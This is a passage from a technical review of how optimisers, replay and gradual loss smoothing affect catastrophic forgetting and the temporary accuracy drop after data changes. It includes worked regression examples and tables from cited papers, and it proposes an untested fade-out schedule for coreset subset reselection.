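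Adam's running average of squared gradients contains useful information about the old data. *Fishers for Free?* used it in place of the Fisher values in EWC and got slightly better results in all three continual-learning tests. However, EWC freezes the average and uses it to hold the weights near their old values, whereas Adam keeps updating it and never pulls a weight back. Resetting the average at each subset change would show how much protection it gives in practice. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose this reset as one of their tests for measuring the influence of past training.

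### Small networks: SGD, Adam and Shampoo

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) compared plain SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* RMSProp scales steps by squared gradients, as Adam does, but has no momentum. They trained a small network on two classes of MNIST digits until it reached 90 per cent accuracy, then on two other classes, and then repeated both stages.

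Ashley and colleagues found that RMSProp kept far more accuracy on the first pair of digits than the other three optimisers, but plain SGD gave clearly the largest speed-up when the network learnt that pair a second time. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1 per cent with all four optimisers, yet relearning was again fastest with SGD. Adam did poorly in many of their tests. Fast relearning would help if a subset method often brought back the same images, but retention would be needed if it never returned to them.

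All four optimisers are first-order, so the comparison shows only how much they differ from one another. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared Shampoo with SGD and AdamW. They trained small networks on three versions of Permuted MNIST in turn, tuned each optimiser separately, and stopped training on each task when test error was lowest. Over ten runs from identical starting weights, Shampoo had higher average accuracy on the three tasks than either of the others.

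In another experiment, the network was trained on pairs of digits for one epoch each. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns each task rather than to a record of the old data. SGD treats each weight separately, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself. They argue that this spreads what it learns over more of the network than necessary. Shampoo accounts for interactions between weights, and the network it trained did use fewer dimensions to represent the digits, which would leave more room for later tasks. However, Shampoo's matrices also contain information from earlier training, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations. Pascanu and colleagues describe the tests as closer to thought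 experiments than to evidence for a method.

### Language models: AdamW, Muon and SAM

Most comparisons from 2026 measure how much a language model's loss rises on its original text after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2-small from scratch with AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions or code. They tried many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Using the same optimiser in both stages gave the least forgetting. SGD could learn the new tasks but caused significantly more forgetting.

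Liu and colleagues explain this with the quadratic estimate. The optimiser used in the first stage influences which directions around the trained weights are sharp, and the same optimiser tends to avoid those directions in the second stage. On this account, it matters that both stages use the same optimiser, not whether that optimiser uses second derivatives.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested the same pairings on models with 1.2 billion weights. The increases in loss below all come from runs with the same fine-tuning learning rate, while the benchmark scores use the best rate for each pairing.

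| First trained with | Fine-tuned with | Rise in original loss | Average benchmark score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | AdamW | 0.49 | 15.8 |
| AdamW | Muon | 0.73 | 17.2 |
| Muon | AdamW | 0.36 | 17.0 |
| Muon | Muon | 0.38 | 18.8 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that using the same optimiser for training and fine-tuning reduces forgetting, but for the Muon-trained model this holds only after they subtract each optimiser's average effect. In the raw figures, that model forgot no more when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon. Fine-tuning with Muon gave higher scores in both cases, so less forgetting did not mean a better model.

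The effect of the optimiser used in initial training depends on how much data the model has seen. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on models with 30 to 600 million weights. After little initial training, models trained with Muon balanced learning and forgetting better than those trained with AdamW, but with more data the AdamW models overtook them. When the new task was mathematics, this happened at 320 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight for the smallest models and 10 for the largest.

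By that pattern, AdamW should have had the advantage in Zhao and colleagues' models, which saw 20 tokens per weight. The single learning rate may explain the disagreement. In their longer-trained models, Muon's weights were roughly 2.7 times as large as AdamW's, so a step of the same size changed them proportionally less.

The results for SAM are mostly null. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, fine-tuned two small language models on four datasets and compared forgetting at the same loss on the new data. Their FP-SOMA combines Muon with a sharpness-aware step. The table gives the average rise in loss on the original kind of text.

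| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| SAM with SGD | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| AdamW | 0.162 | 0.283 |
| Muon | 0.265 | 0.596 |
| FP-SOMA | 0.221 | 0.591 |

Adding SAM to SGD made no difference. Adding a sharpness-aware step to Muon reduced forgetting by about a sixth on GPT-2 small, with almost all of the reduction on the code dataset, and had almost no effect on Pythia. Geetika and colleagues used very short sharpness-aware steps, whose length they chose for low validation loss, so a longer step might have reduced forgetting more.

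The small rises in loss under SGD do not show that it forgets least. Geetika and colleagues say its models are not comparable with the others because they started from a higher loss. They also write that every run started from the same AdamW-trained model, which is hard to reconcile with the different starting losses. If each optimiser started from its own model, the table mixes the effects of the two training stages.

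In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, where models train on their own answers to mathematics problems, distance alone explained little of the forgetting. In the Muon-trained model, further training with Muon moved the weights 3.4 times as far as training with AdamW. With the same largest eigenvalue, the bound would allow over 11 times as much forgetting. But the original loss rose by 0.040 with Muon and 0.038 with AdamW, a difference within the variation between runs. The change in the model's output probabilities was a better guide to forgetting than the distance its weights moved. This fits the reasoning behind EWC, because for small moves ½δᵀFδ measures how much the output probabilities change.

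None of these comparisons includes SOAP or K-FAC, and all of them switch to a different task or kind of text. The closest test of training on changing subsets of one dataset is still the AdaHessian experiment by Pooladzandi and colleagues, which measured final accuracy rather than forgetting.

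## The drop that appears even when all old data are replayed

Penalties on weight changes protect accuracy on old data that the network no longer trains on. Replay is more direct because the network keeps training on old examples alongside new ones. It prevents much of the lasting forgetting, but accuracy on old data can still fall sharply in the first few steps after new data arrive. This drop occurs even when the network replays every old example, so missing data cannot be its only cause.

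### Testing accuracy at every step

Continual learning researchers usually measured accuracy only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, measured it after every training step. They mainly tested experience replay, which keeps a random sample of old examples in a buffer and draws half of each mini-batch from it.

Two of De Lange and colleagues' benchmarks, Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, present ten classes two at a time. Split Mini-ImageNet presents 100 classes in groups of five. Mini-DomainNet keeps the same 126 classes throughout but changes the kind of picture, for example from clip art to paintings. For each old task, they recorded the lowest accuracy after the network had learnt it, then averaged these minimums.

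| | Images in buffer | Lowest accuracy, tested every step (%) | Lowest accuracy, tested every 1,000 steps (%) | Largest fall within ten steps (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split-MNIST | 2,000 | 73.0 | 91.3 | 18.4 |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 56.6 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 1,000 | 9.6 | 16.5 | 15.1 |

On Split-MNIST, infrequent testing missed 18 points of the drop in accuracy. On Split Mini-ImageNet, the network finished with an average accuracy of 32.9 per cent, although its accuracy on nearly every old task had been close to zero at some point. Even testing every 100 steps completely missed a drop to zero on one Split-CIFAR-10 task in two of five runs.

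The falls to zero partly reflect the arrival of new classes. Mini-DomainNet adds no classes, and its largest fall was much smaller.

De Lange and colleagues also varied how much the data changed, by rotating all the MNIST digits by a fixed angle between tasks. Raising the angle from 10 to 80 degrees reduced the lowest accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent, but reduced final accuracy by only 6.6 points, about a quarter as much.

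### Why the first steps go wrong

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into two parts:

g = α·g_new + (1 − α)·g_old

Here g_new comes from the new examples, g_old comes from the replayed ones, and α sets the balance between them. When the network has just trained on the old data, g_old is close to zero, so the first updates come almost entirely from the new examples. These updates move the weights away from values that suited the old data. The replayed examples then produce larger gradients, and the network relearns what it has lost. On Split-MNIST, the measured gradients of the replayed examples were close to zero at each change of task.

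The earlier regression with two examples shows the same sequence. The model has fitted A, so its weights are (1, 0). It now trains on A and B together, weighted equally, at a learning rate of 0.1. Both inputs have length 1, so the size of each example's gradient equals the size of the model's error on it.

| Step | Size of A's gradient (old) | Size of B's gradient (new) | Squared error on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
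| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.026 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Only B's gradient contributes to the first step. The error on A rises at first, but by step 13 A's gradient is large enough to stop the first weight from moving further, and the error starts to fall. The combined loss on A and B falls at every step, even while the error on A is rising. Training on B alone raised the squared error on A to 0.230 and left it there. Replay lowers that peak by about four fifths and makes the increase temporary.

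Even this smaller rise is avoidable. The straight line from (1, 0) to the joint solution (1, 1) changes only the second weight, which has no effect on A, so the error on A stays at zero along the line. Gradient descent leaves this line because it follows the steepest slope. Newton's method would stay on it by using the curvature of the loss on both examples. Newton's method did not help when the model trained on B alone, because it then had no information about A.

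EWC has the same weakness at the start as replay, because its penalty has zero gradient until the weights move. Training a network to match its own earlier outputs has no effect at first either, because the outputs have not yet changed. De Lange and colleagues found transient drops with both methods.

### Replaying all the old data

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested whether the drop occurs because a small buffer represents the old data imperfectly. They kept every old example and trained the network on all the tasks so far. Accuracy on the first task still fell severely when a new task arrived in Domain CIFAR-100, a benchmark in which the network sorts photographs into 20 broad categories and each task supplies a different class from every category.

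The table compares full replay with a buffer of 100 images per class. The final figure is an average over all tasks, and the lowest figure is the average of each task's minimum.

| | Buffer, lowest (%) | Buffer, final (%) | Full replay, lowest (%) | Full replay, final (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
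| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 8.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 28.1 |

Full replay raised final accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The gap between lowest and final accuracy is only a rough measure of the drop, because the two averages do not cover exactly the same tasks. Domain CIFAR-100 was the only benchmark where this gap clearly shrank, from 15 points to under 10, and on two others it grew.

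Hess and colleagues concluded that researchers should change how a network reaches the joint solution as well as the loss it minimises. They tried gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that conflicts with the old data's gradient. In the regression example, projection would do nothing at the first step, when A's gradient is zero, but would then hold A's squared error at about 0.002. On real networks, a simple version, A-GEM, made no significant difference. A stricter version, GEM, raised the lowest accuracy on Rotated MNIST by a point, but it halved final accuracy on Domain CIFAR-100 with a limited buffer and took four times as long to train. With full replay on that benchmark, few updates conflicted with the old gradients, so projection rarely changed them.

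Hess and colleagues found little or no drop on the photographic benchmarks when the network saw each new photograph only once and the learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.1. A network that has not fully fitted its old data still has sizeable gradients on them, which would explain this, though the lower learning rate probably helped too. A single pass does not always prevent the drop, since De Lange and colleagues saw accuracy fall by nearly 40 points within ten steps on a single-pass version of Split-MNIST.

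### When the data come from the same distribution

Subset reselection does not change the task, so the most relevant test is one in which the old and new data have the same distribution. Hess and colleagues describe a follow-up to their work that also found the drop in this setting. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on a random half of CIFAR-10, then on both halves together. Test accuracy fell from 89 to 74 per cent just after they added the second half. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 65 to 38 per cent, and without replay of the first half it fell to 20. Replaying all the old data therefore reduced the drop only from 45 points to 27. Lee and Storkey also saw sudden drops when they switched between random chunks of data.

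Accuracy took about 3,500 to 4,500 steps, or roughly five epochs on the full dataset, to return consistently to its earlier level. The AdaCore experiment trained on each subset for 400 steps. Its learning rate and batch size were different, but a recovery this slow would not finish before the subset was replaced.

Accuracy also fell on test images the network had never trained on, so near-zero gradients on the old images don't fully explain this result. Each early step improved accuracy on its own mini-batch while test accuracy fell. A mini-batch of 64 contained about 32 new images, and a network with 65 per cent test accuracy would misclassify about 11 of them. Those few images probably dominated the update, which would make it a poor estimate of the direction that suits the whole dataset.

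This may also be why the drop was large here but small when De Lange and colleagues rotated digits by only 10 degrees. A network trained on MNIST already classifies slightly rotated digits well, but one trained on half of CIFAR-100 misclassifies a third of new photographs. The number of errors on incoming examples may matter more than whether their distribution has changed. If so, a rule that selects images with large gradients would cause deeper drops than random selection.

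The follow-up also checked whether a path with lower loss existed. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights before the second half arrived and the weights after further training, but SGD took a different path, through a region of higher loss.

### Where in the network the drop occurs

Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, asked whether the drop comes from the features a network computes or from its final layer, which turns those features into class predictions. They trained networks with a buffer of old images, then classified the test images both with the final layer and by choosing the class whose average features were closest to those of the image.

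On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, accuracy fell by 54 per cent of its earlier value when the ordinary final layer classified the images, and by 14 per cent when class averages were used instead. Across four experiments, the fall was two to four times as large with the final layer as with class averages. The features therefore remained more useful than one would judge from the network's predictions.

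The comparison favours class averages, because Łapacz and colleagues recomputed them from all the old training images as the features changed. With averages from the buffer alone, the fall on the same benchmark was 24 per cent. They also tested accuracy only once per epoch, so they could have missed brief drops in the quality of the features.

Each of their tasks introduced new classes, which compete with the old ones in the final layer. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports signs of this competition on Split CIFAR-10, where the first task consisted of two kinds of vehicle. With SGD and momentum, accuracy on that task fell by 12 per cent at the third change of task and by 79 per cent at the fourth, which introduced more vehicles. Random subsets contain all the classes from the start, so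 competition in the final layer may account for less of the drop in subset reselection.

### Drops in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained networks to balance either a pole on a cart or a pendulum. The three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each rotated or reflected the numbers describing the system's state in a different way. The network kept training on all the tasks introduced so far, with equal shares of experience from each.

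With all four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one change, then recovered partly or completely. The main runs reset the optimiser at each change. Drops also occurred in control runs that kept the optimiser's state and the stored experience, so the resets did not cause them.

Pusch and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay on straight lines between those saved at the end of each task. For SAC and its version for discrete actions, rewards on the first task stayed close to their normal level along these lines. For DQN and DDPG, rewards fell there too, though for DDPG they fell less than during training. Following a straight line therefore does not always avoid the drop, and the line cannot be found during training without knowing where training will end.

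### What replay repairs

De Lange and colleagues' results with and without replay show that replay helps the network to recover but does much less to protect it during the first few steps. On Split Mini-ImageNet, replay raised final average accuracy from 3.3 to 32.9 per cent, but raised the lowest accuracy only from 0.0 to 0.5 per cent. On Mini-DomainNet, the largest fall within ten steps was 15.1 points with replay and 16.7 without.

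Buffer size mainly affects recovery. On Split-MNIST, De Lange and colleagues compared buffers of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images with one that held every old image. Smaller buffers led to poorer recovery, but the drop appeared at every size. The drop was somewhat smaller when the network replayed every old image, perhaps because a large buffer is harder to fit perfectly, so the gradients on old images stay further from zero.

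The balance between old and new examples affects the first steps more directly. When g_old is zero, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the first update a fifth as large. In the regression example, giving A nine times as much weight as B lowers the peak squared error on A from about 0.04 to 0.002, but learning B then takes about three times as long. De Lange and colleagues chose α for the best final accuracy, which led to values from 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing α based on the lowest accuracy reached during training might have given the old examples more weight.

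Researchers have also looked for better ways to choose which examples to store. Łapacz and colleagues note that, for classification by class averages, several selection strategies did not significantly improve on random choice. Coreset methods could also fill the buffer, but matching gradients works badly if the examples are selected after the network has fitted the old data, because all the old gradients are then close to zero and almost any subset matches their sum.

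Buffers still differ in how well their curvature matches the old data's. As with a training subset, a buffer's gradient drifts away from the old data's as the weights move, unless their Hessians match. A buffer with a matching Hessian would therefore pull the weights back in the right direction once they start to move. Curvature-aware selection thus has a clearer advantage for replay than for choosing a new training subset. It would improve the recovery but not the first step, because the weights have not yet moved.

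In subset reselection, the whole dataset remains available, so replay would mean keeping some images from one subset in the next. Computing time, rather than storage, limits how much can be replayed. If the network has already learnt half the images in each subset, only half of the training computation goes to new ones. AdaCore's repeated selection of the same images may act as unplanned replay.

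### Momentum and optimiser state at the change

Momentum can deepen the drop by making the weights overshoot. In the regression example, a momentum of 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives about the same long-run speed as plain gradient descent at 0.1, but raises the peak squared error on A from 0.043 to 0.090. The model has already fitted A, so the momentum is zero when the data change, and resetting it then would make no difference. The overshoot comes entirely from gradients that accumulate after the change.

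Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues compared optimisers on five image benchmarks with full replay, then repeated the runs with the optimiser's stored state cleared at each change. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the first task, as a percentage of the accuracy just before each change.

| | SGD | SGD with momentum | Momentum, reset | Adam | Adam, reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
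| Split MNIST | 3.4 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 24.1 | 42.5 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 19.3 |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 33.2 | 40.9 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 56.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 5.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 29.5 |

Plain SGD had smaller drops than SGD with momentum on four of the five benchmarks. It also learnt less on mini-ImageNet, where its final accuracy was 43.0 per cent, against 46.8 with momentum. Resetting momentum reduced the average drop on every benchmark, but the reduction was large only on Split CIFAR-10. As in the regression example, momentum from before the change seems to be a smaller problem than momentum that builds up after it.

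Resetting Adam helped on three benchmarks and made the drop worse on two. Adam's running average of squared gradients can be tiny after the network has fitted the old data, which makes its next steps larger. If the old gradients were zero and the new ones are constant, Adam's step for each weight reaches about 6.5 times the learning rate after ten steps with the common decay rates of 0.9 for gradients and 0.999 for squared gradients. With the 0.99 that Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues used for squared gradients, it reaches about twice the learning rate. After a reset, Adam's bias correction keeps the step equal to the learning rate. But a reset also discards information about which weights have noisy gradients and need small steps, which may be why it sometimes makes the drop worse.

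Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, likewise argue that Adam's old records make the weights move abruptly away from the previous solution. Their optimiser limits how far the weights move from their values at the last change, and pulls them back more strongly whenever they exceed the limit. They trained small sets of added weights in a pretrained network on 100 image tasks, without replay. Final accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the limit and 0.7 per cent with ordinary Adam. This shows that limiting movement helps, but does not isolate the effect of Adam's old records. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) reports a method that greatly reduces the drop in large pretrained networks.

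Discarding the optimiser state made no lasting difference when a language model with 405 million weights switched to a new text collection (*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, 2024). The loss differed slightly at first between the run that kept the state and the run that discarded it, but was similar after 40 billion tokens. Both runs raised the learning rate gradually after the switch, so the comparison does not show whether this warm-up helped.

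### Learning rate at the change

A lower learning rate reduces overshoot but does not by itself change the path that gradient descent follows. In the regression example without momentum, the squared error on A peaks at 0.043 with a learning rate of 0.1. With an extremely low rate, it peaks later but still reaches 0.041. With momentum, a low enough rate would reduce the peak from 0.090 to about 0.041. Warm-up should therefore help most when momentum or noisy mini-batches make the early steps too large.

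Raising the learning rate when the training data change can make the drop larger. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues tested a version of SGD on Split MNIST whose learning rate rose when the network became uncertain, as it does when new classes arrive. The network learnt new tasks well but had the largest average drop of the four versions they compared. Their own method also takes larger steps when the network is uncertain, but it temporarily scales up the network's weights as well, and it kept the average drop to 1.7 per cent.

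Warm-up shrinks the old and new gradients by the same factor, so their balance doesn't change. Gradually increasing the weight of only the new examples gives the old gradients time to grow before the new ones reach full strength. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a substantially smaller drop with this approach.

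## Changing gradually from the old data to the new

Loss smoothing gradually shifts training from the old data to the new, so the first updates after a change still use some old examples. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues report that this reduces the temporary drop in performance and helps the network retain earlier skills. But in the one experiment that gave replay and smoothing equal amounts of old data, replay preserved the old skill just as well. They did not test either method on changing subsets of one dataset.

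### The smoothed loss

Let J_old be the loss on the old data and J_new the loss on the new data. For the first τ steps after the change, the network minimises

J = (1 − α)·J_old + α·J_new, with α = k/τ at step k

After that, α stays at 1 and the network trains on the new data alone. Estimating J_old may take very little old data. In experiments with long sequences of tasks, Patil and colleagues found that a single stored batch of 256 examples was generally enough.

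The regression with two examples shows how temporary access to old data can prevent lasting forgetting. Suppose the model has fitted A, and training then shifts gradually from A to B over 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The squared error on A peaks below 0.01 and ends below 0.001, compared with 0.230 after an abrupt change. While both examples contribute to the loss, only the joint solution (1, 1) gives zero loss, and the model almost reaches it before A disappears. Training on B alone then hardly changes the model's weights, because the error on B is already close to zero. This works only if the shift is slow enough and one set of weights fits both examples.

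With a replay buffer, old examples stay in use after the change, so the method gives each example its own weight. If ρ is the final weight of a replayed example and a rises from 0 to 1 over τ steps, the weights are

new example: a(1 − ρ)

example that has just entered the buffer: (1 − a)(1 − ρ) + aρ

With ρ = 0.3, the weight of new examples rises from 0 to 0.7, while the weight of examples from the task just finished falls from 0.7 to 0.3. With ρ = 0.5, only the new examples' weight changes. In the regression, keeping A at full weight and raising B's weight over 100 steps lowers the peak squared error on A from 0.043 to about 0.015. The model also learns B more slowly, and its error on B after 50 steps is 0.31, compared with 0.11 when B has full weight from the start.

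### Split CIFAR-10 and sequences of 100 tasks

Patil and colleagues tested the version with a replay buffer on Split CIFAR-10. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell much less after each change than it did with an abrupt switch. Elsewhere in their paper, an abrupt switch means training on the new data alone. If it means the same here, replay itself could explain part of the improvement.

They also trained small networks on sequences of 100 tasks made from CIFAR-10. Each task either rearranged the pixels in a new fixed order or reassigned the labels, so that every dog might be labelled "ship", for example. Smoothing raised both training and test accuracy, with larger gains on later tasks. Accuracy was measured only on the current task, so these gains show better learning but not necessarily less forgetting. When the labels changed, the signals just before the output layer changed much less with smoothing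 than without it, although the final predictions changed about as much. The network apparently kept its features and relearnt mainly the output layer.

Several control runs help to explain the gains:

- Fading in the new data without using any old data, which amounts to a learning-rate warm-up, worked about as well as smoothing for rearranged pixels but had little effect for reassigned labels.
- Doubling the batch size, so that each step used as many examples as smoothing does, helped only slightly.
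- Replacing the old loss with an EWC penalty on the same kind of schedule was much less effective. Patil and colleagues suggest that the penalty describes the old loss only near the old weights, so it stops being useful after the first few steps.
- Smoothing throughout each 20,000-step task clearly reduced accuracy. The best durations were 500 steps for rearranged pixels and 5,000 for reassigned labels.

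Smoothing for too long may not do the same harm in subset reselection. When labels change, the same image has different labels in the old and new data, so a long overlap is bound to interfere with learning. Two subsets of one dataset do not conflict in this way. The warm-up result is harder to apply because subset reselection changes neither the pixel order nor the meaning of the labels.

### Smoothing compared with constant replay

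Patil and colleagues' most informative comparison used a vision transformer, a type of image network, already trained on ImageNet. They trained it for 60 epochs on each of six kinds of picture in DomainNet, such as sketches and paintings, and included ImageNet data for part of the run. Replay held ImageNet's weight at 0.5 and then stopped abruptly, while smoothing lowered the weight steadily from 1 to 0. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

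| Share of training that used ImageNet (%) | ImageNet, replay | ImageNet, smoothing | DomainNet, replay | DomainNet, smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (abrupt switch) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 25 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

Both schedules give ImageNet an average weight of 0.5 while it is in use, and they preserved performance on it about equally well. Smoothing did better on the new data, but never by more than 0.25 points. Here the longest fade gave the best results on both datasets.

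In the 5 per cent row, using ImageNet for only the first 3 epochs raised final ImageNet accuracy from 14 to about 50 per cent, even though the network then trained for 57 epochs without it. The first steps after the change must therefore cause much of the lasting forgetting in this experiment. One reason may be that the output layer for DomainNet started with random weights, so the early gradients passing through it were poorly suited to updating the rest of the network. Subset reselection adds no new output layer, so a gradual change could have a much smaller benefit there.

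Keeping some old data also helped in language models, but the results don't show that the fade itself matters. Patil and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on two sets of instructions, starting from seven checkpoints trained on 1.4 to 3.1 trillion tokens. After an abrupt switch, the checkpoints with more initial training tended to end up worse. When the switch was smoothed over 16 to 128 steps, performance held steady or improved as initial training increased. Constant replay also reduced the damage.

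In reinforcement learning, Patil and colleagues gradually shifted training from recorded experience to new experience. The average score over three groups of control problems was 77.6, compared with 58.2 for an abrupt switch. The best transition lasted 50,000 steps in two of the groups and 250,000 in the third, a set of mazes where rewards are rare and the recorded experience stays useful for longer. These scores measure performance after the change and not forgetting directly.

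### A fade-out schedule for subset reselection

Loss smoothing could be applied to subset reselection with the following schedule, which has not been tested. On CIFAR-10 with S = 10 per cent, R = 20 and mini-batches of 128, an epoch is about 40 steps. At each change, the old subset fades out over the first two epochs, so τ = 80 steps.

| Epochs since the change | Steps | Weight of old subset | Weight of new subset |
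| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 20 | 80 to 800 | 0 | 1 |

These weights multiply any coreset weights. An image with a coreset weight of 40 would have a combined weight of 10 after half an epoch and 20 after one, so the fade would limit the large early steps that heavily weighted images can cause.

If each step of the fade uses one mini-batch from each subset, every change adds two epochs of computation. A 200-epoch run has nine changes, so it needs 18 extra epochs, or 9 per cent more training time. Mixing the two subsets in one mini-batch avoids this extra computation. At step 20, for example, the mini-batch would hold 96 old images and 32 new ones. Storing the old subset takes almost no memory, because the images are already in the full dataset.

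As with replay, the old subset's gradients are close to zero when the fade begins, so at first the fade acts much like a learning-rate warm-up. A fair test would compare the fade with an abrupt change and with warm-up alone, and measure accuracy on the old subset at every step.

A two-epoch fade may also be too short. When researchers added the second half of CIFAR-10 to the first, accuracy dropped and took thousands of steps to recover. An 80-step fade might only delay such a drop. The network would then train for 18 epochs on the new subset alone, with nothing to stop it forgetting the old one unless its weights already suited both. Fading over ten epochs would allow more time to reach such weights, but would add 45 per cent to the training time if it used separate mini-batches.

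### Replacing only part of the subset

Another option is to replace a few images at a time. Replacing 250 of the 5,000 images every epoch, oldest first, would keep each image in use for 20 epochs, as at R = 20. But just after a replacement, a mini-batch of 128 would contain about six new images on average, instead of 128.

With gradient-based selection, changing the subset gradually means either scoring the dataset 20 times as often or choosing a whole subset at once and adding it in instalments. In the second case, the last images would be added 19 epochs after scoring, by which time their gradients might be very different. CRAIG's weights would also need updating, because each one depends on which other images are in the subset.

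Jiang, Okhrin and Rockinger (2026), in *Estimating "Realized" Skewness using Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a network on simulated share prices, keeping a fraction of the previous epoch's data and generating the rest afresh. They write that replacing all the data made gradients noisy and caused catastrophic forgetting, and they describe a zigzag in the loss. But the zigzag came from runs in which each epoch was a single fresh batch. Ordinary sampling noise would produce the same pattern, so the zigzag is weak evidence of forgetting.

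Liu and Mou (2026) studied gradual change more carefully in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* In their "task sampling", a fraction 1 − α of the training examples comes from the old task and a fraction α from the new one, with α rising in steps. On average, the gradient on a random mini-batch from this mixture equals the gradient of the smoothed loss. Liu and Mou trained a small language model on a series of letter ciphers. With abrupt changes, performance fell markedly after 12 ciphers, but it stayed close to perfect when α rose by 0.02 at a time. Steps of 0.5 helped only partly.

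They measured loss of plasticity, the declining ability to learn new tasks, rather than memory of old ones. Their theory is also hard to apply to subsets because it assumes that each small change slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, so that the weights stay in the same valley. Exchanging a few training images does not generally change the loss that way.

Raju, Daruwalla and Lipasti (2021), in *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning*, tested partial replacement on CIFAR-10 with S = 30 per cent. Their method selected the images with the highest losses every ten epochs, and it chose about 15 per cent of the dataset at nearly every opportunity. They then trained new networks, using what they had learnt from the first run:

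| Subset | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Reselected by loss every 10 epochs | 93.3 |
| Constant core of 15%, with the rest redrawn at random | 92.5 |
| Same 30% throughout | 89.5 |

Renewing half the subset recovered 3.0 of the 3.8 points that the unchanging subset lost. No run redrew the whole 30 per cent at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the core helped. The approach also depends on the dataset, since Raju and colleagues found almost no images in CIFAR-100 that their method selected every time.

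Some selection rules replace only part of the subset even without a schedule for gradual change. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), a paper on selecting examples for fine-tuning language models, the top 1,000 examples by an earlier checkpoint's scores included 78 to 90 per cent of the top 1,000 by up-to-date scores. Reselecting the whole subset would therefore have replaced only 100 to 220 examples. CRAIG's subsets on CIFAR-10 changed almost as much as randomly chosen ones, so replacing them gradually would make more difference.

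Training can also shrink the subset gradually and then return to the full dataset at once. *A Simple Non-i.i.d. Sampling Approach for Efficient Training and Better Generalization* (2018) describes a method that keeps only the hardest 90 per cent of the current examples every two epochs, which leaves 59 per cent of the dataset after five cuts. To prevent forgetting, the method brings back every example at epochs 30, 60 and 90. The learning rate falls at the same epochs, so any jump in accuracy there could come from either change.

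### Limiting weights and averaging scores

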